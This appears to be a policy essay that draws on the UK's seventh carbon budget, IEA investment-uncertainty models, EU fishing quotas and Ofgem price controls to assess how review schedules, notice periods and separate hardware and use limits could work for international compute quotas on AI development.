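The seventh budget covers 2038 to 2042 and allows 535 million tonnes of greenhouse gases, measured as carbon dioxide. That averages 107 million tonnes a year, about 87% below the 1990 level, according to a statement to Parliament by the energy secretary, Miliband (2026). Parliament passed the budget on June 24, 2026, six days before the legal deadline (ekavc, *Thinking through the UK’s seventh carbon budget*). This extended Britain's published limits from the end of 2037 to the end of 2042. Because a new budget is due every five years, the limits always reach at least eleven and a half years ahead.

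After the deadline for setting a budget, ministers can alter it only if significant changes have affected the basis of the original decision. Once the budget period has begun, only changes since its start count. Ministers must also seek the committee's advice and win a vote in Parliament. These conditions work as a reopener, but what counts as significant is a matter of judgment.

No government appears to have used this power. In 2014 ministers reviewed the fourth budget, for 2023 to 2027, and left it unchanged. The fifth budget shows the drawback of this stability. Parliament approved it in 2016, committing Britain to a 57% cut by 2032 (Cuff, *Parliament formally approves fifth carbon budget*). In 2019 Parliament raised the goal for 2050 from an 80% cut to net zero, but it kept the fifth budget, which ministers had designed for the weaker goal. The government made up the difference by setting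 a stricter sixth budget for 2033 to 2037.

Even an unchanged budget gives a plant owner limited certainty, because it binds the government and not any particular company. Ministers can meet the same national total by requiring more of carmakers and less of power stations, or change the rules for one industry without changing the budget. In November 2026 the Climate Change Committee warned them against weakening the mandate that requires carmakers to sell a rising share of zero-emission vehicles. A company that built a factory to supply electric cars would depend more on that mandate than on the budget for 2038.

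Investors also probably do not fully believe the budgets. In October 2025 the Conservative leader promised to repeal the Act. Conservatives in the House of Lords tried and failed to add a statement of regret to the seventh budget. In the House of Commons, the Conservatives and Reform UK opposed the new target, according to BusinessGreen's *'A decisive moment': MPs back new 2040 climate target*. Britain must hold at least two general elections before 2038, and a government that repealed the Act would not need to show that circumstances had changed. These votes are only indirect evidence of what investors think, but a lender financing a 25-year plant would be unwise to ignore them.

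### How companies respond as a decision approaches

A company may postpone a profitable investment if it expects to learn something important by waiting. Suppose a low-carbon plant costs $1 billion. It will earn $1.4 billion if the government keeps its climate policy and $0.8 billion if it weakens the policy, and both outcomes are equally likely. Building now gives an expected profit of $100 million. If the company waits, it can build only if the government keeps the policy, which raises the expected profit to $200 million, but the profit comes later.

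With a 10% discount rate, waiting is worth $182 million if the government decides in one year and $124 million if it decides in five. The company would wait in both cases. If the decision is ten years away, waiting is worth only $77 million, and the company would build now. A real plant would also earn money under the existing policy until the decision, which makes building now more attractive when the decision is far away.

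The IEA applied this reasoning to power plants in *Climate Policy Uncertainty and Investment Risk* (2007). In its model, carbon prices drifted randomly with a standard deviation of 7.75% a year, and a single policy decision in year 6 or year 11 could change the price by −100% to +100%, with every value equally likely. The model simulated thousands of price paths and worked backwards from the end of a plant's life to find when investing was better than waiting.

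The clearest results are for carbon capture, equipment that removes carbon dioxide from a plant's exhaust so that the owner can store it underground. The table shows how high the expected carbon price per tonne must be for a company to add this equipment immediately.

| | Coal plant | Gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Future price certain | $38 | $57 |
| Policy decision in year 11 | $44 | $67 |
| Policy decision in year 6 | $52 | $77 |

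Uncertainty raised the required price by about 16% to 18% with ten stable years ahead, and by 35% to 37% with five. The effect was smaller for a company choosing between new coal and gas plants. Electricity prices had to rise by 5% to 6% for it to invest ten years before the decision, and by 8% to 9% for it to invest five years before.

Carbon capture is so sensitive to climate policy because companies have no other reason to buy it. Ordinary power plants earn money by selling electricity, and the IEA found that fuel prices were usually a larger risk to them than climate policy, as long as governments set policy far enough ahead.

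Uncertainty also encouraged owners to keep old plants. In one case, if prices were certain, it made sense to replace a coal plant immediately with a more profitable gas plant. With uncertain prices, keeping the coal plant could be the better choice, because the owner could switch it off if carbon prices rose and lose no more than its fixed costs of about $30,000 per megawatt a year. Sullivan and Blyth warned in *Climate Change Policy Uncertainty and the Electricity Industry* that emissions could stay high as a result.

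The IEA recommended that governments always keep carbon prices visible at least ten years ahead, because a new power plant recovers most of its cost between 5 and 15 years after the decision to invest. It found that distant goals, such as a target for 2050, did little to reduce risk without milestones in between. It also warned that investment could stall shortly before a new trading period if governments announced its cap late.

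These numbers come from a model, not from records of what companies did. The IEA called them illustrative and acknowledged that its assumptions could bias the results in opposite directions. A ±100% price change may overstate the uncertainty, and real companies rarely learn everything on one day, so waiting may be worth less than in the model. But the model treats investors as indifferent to risk, and cautious investors would wait longer. *Investment risks under uncertain climate change policy* (Blyth, Bradley and colleagues, 2007) and *Evaluating the power investment options with uncertainty in climate policy* (Yang, Blyth and colleagues, 2008) present results from the same model, so they don't independently confirm the IEA's numbers.

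### Why a tonne is easier to cap than a FLOP

A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2038 will warm the planet about as much as one emitted today, so Britain's seventh carbon budget, if left unchanged, will still limit what its drafters meant it to limit. But if algorithms kept improving at 3× a year, a compute quota set eleven and a half years ahead would permit about 300,000 times as much effective compute when it took effect as when it was set. Nobody can forecast algorithmic progress that far ahead, but even much slower progress would defeat the quota's purpose.

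The IEA thought that governments could safely commit to climate targets 10 to 15 years ahead because many of the worst effects of climate change develop over several decades. That reasoning doesn't hold for compute, but the IEA's advice to keep policy set a constant number of years ahead still applies, though the period would have to be shorter. Chips need less protection from policy changes than power plants do, since owners typically write them off over about five years. Data center buildings, especially those with 15-year leases, need protection closer to what power plants need.

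The incentive to wait also applies to data centers, but probably less strongly while demand for AI is high, because a company that delays gives up revenue and may lose customers to competitors. The nearest equivalent to carbon capture would be equipment that companies buy only because of a quota, such as devices that let inspectors verify what chips are doing. Manufacturers of this equipment would have little reason to build factories if they thought the quota might soon disappear.

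Trading could also let a company with a new data center buy quota from one that was retiring old chips, so the new building would not have to stand empty. But unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide, which does the same harm whichever plant emits it, a given amount of compute may be more dangerous in one large training run than in a thousand small ones. A tradable compute quota would therefore need a separate limit on the size of training runs.

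Letting developers save unused quota would be even riskier. An EU allowance saved for three years still covers one tonne of emissions, but a developer who saved the right to perform 10^24 operations for three years could do with it what would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 at the start, again assuming that efficiency improves 3× a year. Regulators could make unused quota expire, but then its price might collapse at the end of each period, as the price of EU allowances did in 2007.

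A formula like the reserve's would be difficult to apply to algorithmic progress. The Commission can count allowances almost exactly, but central estimates of algorithmic progress range from 2.5× to 60× a year. The EU's delay of 8 to 20 months would also be a problem, because with progress of 3× a year, the capability that a quota allows would grow by a factor of two to six before the correction was complete. The corrections would also have to be much larger. The reserve withdrew 275.5 million allowances in its previous cycle, equal to about 18% of average yearly emissions since 2013, whereas holding capability constant against progress of 3× a year would mean cutting a compute quota by 67% every year.

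## Review schedules compared in a worked example

The warship quotas, emissions caps and chip allocations differ in many ways besides their review schedules, so an invented example makes it easier to compare the schedules alone.

Suppose an agreement lets a state run 1,000 MW of AI data centers, about a fifth more than the computing equipment at Abilene uses. When the quota takes effect, 700 MW is already running. A developer then commits to a new 300 MW site, which will take three years to build. All the chips are equally efficient, so a megawatt always stands for the same amount of computing power, but better algorithms let that power do three times as much each year. The regulator wants to hold the state's AI capability at its starting level and cuts the quota at each review by as much as that requires. (A real regulator might accept some growth and cut less.)

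### How far capability drifts

A quota can go uncorrected for as long as the review interval and the notice period combined. The table shows the factor by which the state's capability could grow in that time if algorithms improve by 2×, 3× or 10× a year.

| Schedule | Time without correction | 2× | 3× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed three-year quota | 3 years | 8 | 27 | 1,000 |
| Yearly revision, no notice | 1 year | 2 | 3 | 10 |
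| Yearly revision, three years' notice | 4 years | 16 | 81 | 10,000 |
| Published formula that assumes 3× | 3 years | 0.3 | 1 | 37 |
| Two limits: training | 6 months | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Two limits: hardware | 4 years | 16 | 81 | 10,000 |

The formula lowers the quota continuously, at the rate that would cancel out a 3× yearly improvement in algorithms, and the regulator checks the rate after three years. If algorithms improve only 2× a year, the quota falls too fast and the state is left with 30% of its starting capability. If they improve 10× a year, capability grows 37-fold before the regulator corrects the formula.

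The last schedule combines a hardware limit of 1,000 MW, reviewed yearly with three years' notice, and a use limit on training that the regulator revises every six months without notice. A revision could take effect during a developer's training run. If the regulator let developers finish runs already under way, a three-month run would raise the drift at 3× from 1.7 to 2.3.

Yearly revision with three years' notice performs worst, because the regulator never catches up with algorithmic progress. In year 1 the regulator sees that algorithms have improved threefold and announces a quota of 333 MW for year 4. By then each megawatt can do 81 times as much as at the start, so the reduced quota still allows 27 times the original capability. The allowed capability rises to 81 times the original before the next cut takes effect in year 5. The regulator could forecast growth three years ahead, but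 would then risk the same errors as the formula.

### What the developer knows at the start

The next table follows the 300 MW site to its opening day in year 3, with algorithms improving at 3× a year.

| Schedule | Opening-day quota known at the start? | Quota on opening day | Capacity above the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed three-year quota | No | 37 MW | 963 MW |
| Yearly revision, no notice | No | 37 MW | 963 MW |
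| Yearly revision, three years' notice | Yes | 1,000 MW | None until year 4, then 667 MW |
| Published formula | Yes | 37 MW | 963 MW, or 663 MW if the developer doesn't build |
| Two limits | Yes | 1,000 MW | None |

The fixed three-year quota stays constant during construction but expires on the day the site opens, so the developer would finish the site and then lose the right to use it. Yearly revision without notice leaves the same 1,000 MW of committed capacity exposed, but the first cut, to 333 MW, gives the developer an early warning. It could then stop building with two years of construction still to pay for.

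With three years' notice, the developer knows that it can open the whole site. But the 333 MW quota takes effect a year after the site opens, when an owner writing off chips over five years would still have 80% of their cost to recover. The notice therefore covers construction but little of the time needed to recover the cost of the chips.

The formula is predictable, but it would still ruin most owners. To hold capability constant, it has to cut 1,000 MW to 37 MW in three years, which is about a third of the power used by one of Abilene's eight buildings. The figure would be 125 MW at 2× a year and 1 MW at 10× a year. The developer would anticipate the cut and not build, which saves the cost of the new site. The owners of the 700 MW already running would have to idle 663 MW, and knowing the date in advance would not give them another use for the chips.

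A predictable formula suits investors much better when it allows growth. Plan A, a scenario by Larsen and others at the AI Futures Project, caps growth in the production of computing power and robots at fourfold a year, according to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*. If a state's computing power grew fourfold each year and its algorithms improved threefold, its capability would grow twelvefold each year. Owners could plan around such a cap, but it is meant to slow growth and would not keep capability anywhere near constant.

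### Separate limits for hardware and use

Under the two-limit schedule, all 1,000 MW can keep running. Suppose the use limit starts at 15% of the state's computing power, the share that Larsen and Dean proposed for capabilities R&D. Developers may then use 150 MW to train and improve models. To hold capability constant, the regulator cuts this limit to 87 MW after six months, 50 MW after a year and 5.6 MW after three years. The owners switch the freed capacity to running existing models and lose only the difference between what the two kinds of work pay.

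*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors this kind of arrangement over switching chips off, because AI systems may be creating a lot of economic value or supporting critical services. The arrangement has three weaknesses: running models also contributes to AI capabilities, inspectors have to distinguish it from training, and the chips remain available if the state leaves the agreement.

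**Running models.** *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) points out that spending more computing power on running a model gives better results. If running models becomes 3× more efficient each year, the 1,000 MW could do 81 times as much work by year 4 as at the start. Some of that work could be AI research, which would speed up the progress the use limit is meant to contain.

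A use limit can cover AI research as well as training, as Larsen and Dean's does. Weil and colleagues also note that a model with more training tends to perform better when run with the same amount of computing power, so a cap on training still limits what the extra running can achieve. Some of the efficiency gains come from training new, smaller models, which the use limit would slow. These replies are weaker if existing models are already dangerous. The regulator would then have to cap running too, and owners would lose the permitted work that makes the design affordable.

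*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 technical methods for monitoring and enforcing limits. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how the chips are connected. Software trained on such signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but only where operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against developers who disguise their training as something else. Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

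Meters built into the chips could count operations directly. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters that a regulator could adapt, but Ansari considers this the weakest option against cheating because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging. Allowing only chips designed for running models would not solve the problem either. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, some of these chips are still too useful for training.

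The example also shows that monitoring has to become more precise over time. At the start, secretly moving 1% of the state's capacity to training would add 10 MW to the permitted 150 MW. After three years, when only 5.6 MW is permitted, the same 10 MW would nearly triple the amount of training. Software that is right 95% of the time could not rule out a diversion that small. Inspectors stationed at a few large sites would have a better chance because they could also examine logs and question staff, but the use limit still could not shrink below what they can measure.

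A state that withdrew from the agreement could use all 1,000 MW for training at once. In one week it could do as much training as a state with 37 MW could do in 27 weeks. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises this concern about Plan A, which relies partly on the threat that rivals would destroy a defector's data centers. Forethought doubts that the threat would hold as presidents change and public support for a pause fades, and thinks that even a few days of deliberation could be fatal.

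This is a serious problem, but the formula has it too unless the owners destroy or export the surplus chips, because chips that are switched off can be switched back on. Forethought also argues that destroying data centers would not be enough if the state kept its fabs, and guarantees for chip fabs create the same risk.

The regulator could also shrink the stock slowly. If owners write off chips over five years and the chips' ages are evenly spread, about 200 MW is fully written off each year. A hardware limit that fell by 200 MW a year would not force anyone to switch off chips early. After three years of cuts, the state would still have 400 MW, far more than 37 MW. With three years' notice, those cuts would not begin until year 3. Chip owners would also still be paying 15-year leases on some partly empty buildings.

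A short notice period for leaving the agreement would undermine a long one for changing the hardware limit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends letting a state withdraw with four months' notice if an extraordinary event occurs. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips to train at the limit and started building a site for them. The fastest such project so far took around four months, so members would have time to respond before the site opened. Under this withdrawal rule, the developer's three-year guarantee in the worked example would last only as long as its government chose to stay in the agreement.

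### Limits on the size of a change

A regulator can reassure investors by limiting how much a quota may change at each review. Weil and colleagues recommend something similar for the thresholds in California's AI laws. Lawmakers would set predictable review dates and restrict what an update could do, while still letting the regulator act quickly between reviews.

The EU sets fishing quotas for the main bottom-dwelling species in the North Sea under *Regulation (EU) 2018/973* (2018). Scientists give a range of fishing rates that would keep catches near their long-term maximum, and ministers normally have to choose from the lower part of that range. They may use the upper part to keep a quota's year-to-year change within 20%, but only if the stock of breeding fish is above a set level. Quotas must always keep the chance of the stock falling below a second, lower level under 5%. If the stock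 does fall that far, ministers may stop the fishery.

The 20% figure is therefore a reason for flexibility, not a hard ceiling. The European Commission's *First report on the implementation of the multiannual plans* (2024) shows that quotas rose 250% for North Sea haddock and 346% for whiting between 2019 and 2024, or about 28% and 35% a year on average. The Commission concludes that the plans reduced uncertainty, helped the industry plan and made it easier for ministers to agree on cuts for weak stocks. But it was assessing its own policy, and it reports no comparison with similar fisheries that had no plan.

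A hard 20% limit on yearly quota cuts would suit computing hardware better than training. If the regulator in the example cut the quota by the full 20% each year, it would still be 512 MW after three years, and the state would have 14 times its starting capability, compared with 27 times if there were no cuts. A 20% yearly cut can offset algorithmic progress of at most 1.25× a year, well below the slowest central estimate. For a hardware limit, however, 20% is close to the rate at which owners write off their chips.

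The fisheries rule also lets ministers smooth out changes only while the stock is healthy. A compute regulator could similarly promise gradual quota changes while tested models stay well below a dangerous level of capability, and drop the promise once they come close.

### Reopeners, compensation and trading

A reopener would limit the damage if algorithms improved faster than the regulator expected. Suppose the formula assumes 3× a year but the true rate is 10×. The state's capability would double in about seven months. If the agreement let the regulator reopen the formula at that point, the error would be 2-fold, rather than the 37-fold it would reach by the scheduled check in year 3. The regulator would need to measure progress every few months to notice in time.

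A reopener weakens any notice that investors were promised. The two-limit design can contain this risk if the reopener applies only to the use limit. Some training runs would then stop after a sudden discovery, but the data centers would stay open. The draft AI treaty's thirty-day rule, which lets a Director-General lower a training limit at once, could serve the same purpose.

If the government has to break a promise about hardware, it could compensate the owner for the notice it failed to give. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, estimates that opening a 100 MW data center one year late costs its owner more than $500 million over the data center's lifetime, or more than 5% of its total value. At that rate, if a cut delayed the 300 MW site in the example by a year, the government would owe at least $1.5 billion. Having to pay this much would make the government more cautious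 about changing the schedule, and lenders could rely on the compensation if it did.

Compensation for the formula's cuts would be far more expensive. Based on Carnegie's figures, the total value is roughly $10 billion per 100 MW, so the 663 MW that existing owners would have to idle could be worth as much as $66 billion, less whatever the owners had already earned from it. The use limit needs no such compensation if developers know from the start that it will change every six months.

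Trading would let the remaining quota go to whoever can use it best, but would not increase the total. After a cut from 1,000 MW to 333 MW, owners would still have to idle 667 MW between them. Scarcer quota would cost more, and who gains from that depends on how the government hands out the permits. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes Plan A, in which the state auctions permits to build computing power or robots and pays out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies need the permits before they build, which makes the charge harder to evade than a later tax. But they also pay for the quota before they know how long it will last, so in a cut they would lose the permit as well as the use of the chips.

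*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes the opposite of the two-limit design. It would cap the computing power used to run models for consumers, let companies trade allowances and leave training uncapped, out of concern that a limit on all use would harm research. This suits its goal of encouraging more efficient AI. But for a state trying to limit capability, it would restrict the work that owners most need to fall back on and leave the training of stronger models unrestricted.

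### Why states may invest too little before a review

States and companies also change their behavior when they know a review is coming. *Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Games* (Harstad, 2010) models this for climate treaties. In each period, countries first invest in technology such as wind power, then decide how much to emit. They can sign a treaty about emissions but not about investment, which is hard for other countries to verify.

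A country that has built many wind farms can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others will ask it to make larger cuts at the next negotiation. Suppose a wind farm costs $100 million, and $70 million of its value will remain when the treaty expires. If the country expected to keep all of that value, its net cost would be $30 million. In Harstad's model, bargaining in effect shares the remaining value among all the countries. With two countries, the builder expects to keep only $35 million, so its net cost rises to $65 million and it builds less. The problem is worst when treaties are short or close to expiry.

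Harstad finds that a short treaty should therefore set tougher limits than would otherwise be best, and that any treaty should become tougher towards its end, to encourage investment. The best results come from a long, ambitious treaty that countries can renegotiate. If talks fail, the existing limits stay in force, and countries that have invested little suffer most. Those countries need a new deal most and have to accept worse terms, so every country has a reason to invest beforehand. *Climate Contracts* (Harstad 2012), the published version of the research, reaches the same conclusion about short treaties. In an article from the University of Oslo, Harstad recommends copying trade agreements, which don't expire but which countries often renegotiate.

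Some investments under a compute quota would follow this pattern. A state that paid for monitoring equipment, or for data centers that other industries could use, could accept a tighter limit more easily. It might therefore invest less in them if it expected its rivals to demand larger cuts from it at the next review. A treaty whose cuts continued by default would reward such investments, much as Harstad suggests.

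But better algorithms also make a tight compute quota easier to tolerate. In a climate treaty, the technology that makes the limit easier to tolerate also reduces emissions, so the treaty is meant to encourage it. Under a hardware limit, more efficient algorithms would raise capability and defeat the limit's purpose. A tight hardware limit could therefore encourage the research that the regulator wants to slow. Harstad's advice applies more safely to a use limit that covers this research.

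The model also treats all countries as alike and leaves out the difficulty of getting them to join and obey a treaty. A state that found the default cuts too harsh might leave, especially if it could do so with a few months' notice.

### Overbuilding to claim a larger share

States may build too much before a review if the regulator divides the quota in proportion to the capacity each already has. Suppose two states run 500 MW each, and the regulator will divide 1,000 MW between them at the next review. If only one of them builds another 500 MW, it will hold two thirds of the total capacity and receive 667 MW. It will have to idle 333 MW, but can still run 167 MW more than if it had not built. If both build, each receives 500 MW again, and a total of 1,000 MW sits idle. Either state could switch on its surplus if it left the agreement.

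A state can plan new construction around a review more easily if it knows the date. With a three-year lead time, a fixed three-year interval gives a state just enough time to finish a new site before the next division of quotas. More frequent reviews would leave too little time for that, although states could still quickly install more chips in existing buildings.

The usual remedy is to divide the quota according to what each party had in an early base year, before it knew about the rule. For cod in the eastern English Channel, the EU regulation on North Sea fishing caps the total engine power of each country's authorized vessels at the highest level active in 2006 or 2007. Those years were more than a decade before the regulation, so a country could not raise its cap by adding boats while ministers negotiated.

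An early base year is harder to defend for compute because capacity is growing fast. If computing power grows nearly fourfold a year, as the estimates for hardware and spending in *From AGI to ASI* imply, the stock two years ago was only about a fourteenth of today's. A state that had built most of its data centers since then would receive a tiny share and have good reason to refuse. As with a cut-off date for contracts, the regulator could choose a base date shortly before the first serious proposal, and count committed projects as well as finished sites. That would remove the reward for a late rush to build without penalizing states for what they had built in recent years.

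A fixed end date creates a related problem. Finke warns that developers who expect no renewal can use the last months of an agreement to prepare for a burst of development. The end date also gives everyone who wants to influence the decision a date to target. Finke still recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would work out when the limits could safely be relaxed, with an optional two-year extension. If the limit stayed fixed for all seven years while algorithms improved at 3× a year, it would become about 2,200 times looser in effect. Finke accepts that a compute limit would only slow AI development, but that much loosening would leave little of the limit to relax.

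### Britain's experiment with longer price controls

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, has tried both shorter and longer review intervals. It caps the revenue that gas and electricity network companies can collect from customers, because each has a monopoly in its area. The companies want to know their revenue before they invest in pipes and cables that last 30 to 40 years.

In 2010, Ofgem decided to set these caps for eight years at a time instead of five. It argued that a longer firm commitment would discourage short-term thinking, and that less frequent reviews would reduce the work for everyone. A review partway through would change only what the companies had to deliver, for example after a shift in government policy, and would not normally reopen their allowed returns.

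The first eight-year caps began in 2013. Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Framework* (2018) announced that the next caps would last five years again. Companies had earned more than Ofgem expected because it had set some cost allowances too high and some performance targets too low, and the narrow mid-period review gave it little power to correct them. Ofgem also doubted that it could foresee every kind of error and write an adjustment clause for each.

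Ofgem considered keeping the eight-year period with a broader review in the middle, but rejected this because it would create "two mini price control periods" without encouraging more long-term thinking than a five-year cap. Most respondents supported the return to five years. The network company Western Power Distribution wanted to finish its own eight-year period before judging the results. Several others warned against going below five years, which they thought would make investment less certain.

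Ofgem's *Future Systems and Network Regulation Core Document* (2023) kept the five-year interval. Some gas companies wanted seven years, partly to finish a pipe replacement program within one period. Ofgem saw no compelling evidence for a change and expected adjustment clauses to deal with known uncertainties, such as a government decision on hydrogen heating due in 2026. It had relied heavily on such clauses in the previous round, when its *RIIO-2 Final Determinations* approved £30 billion of investment at the start and left room for at least another £10 billion as needs became clearer.

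Network companies could accept reviews much shorter than the life of their assets partly because Ofgem protects their past spending separately. Ofgem keeps a running value of what each company has invested, adjusted for inflation, and allows a return on it. A new price control can change that return, but it doesn't make the pipes useless. A compute regulator that wanted short review intervals would need to give data center owners comparable protection, such as the right to keep running existing models.

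Ofgem was also willing to set some allowances for longer than five years if companies could show a clear benefit to customers. But it worried that companies would shift costs between the long and short allowances to increase their profits. Data center owners with a stable hardware limit and a frequently revised use limit would be similarly tempted to record training as ordinary running.
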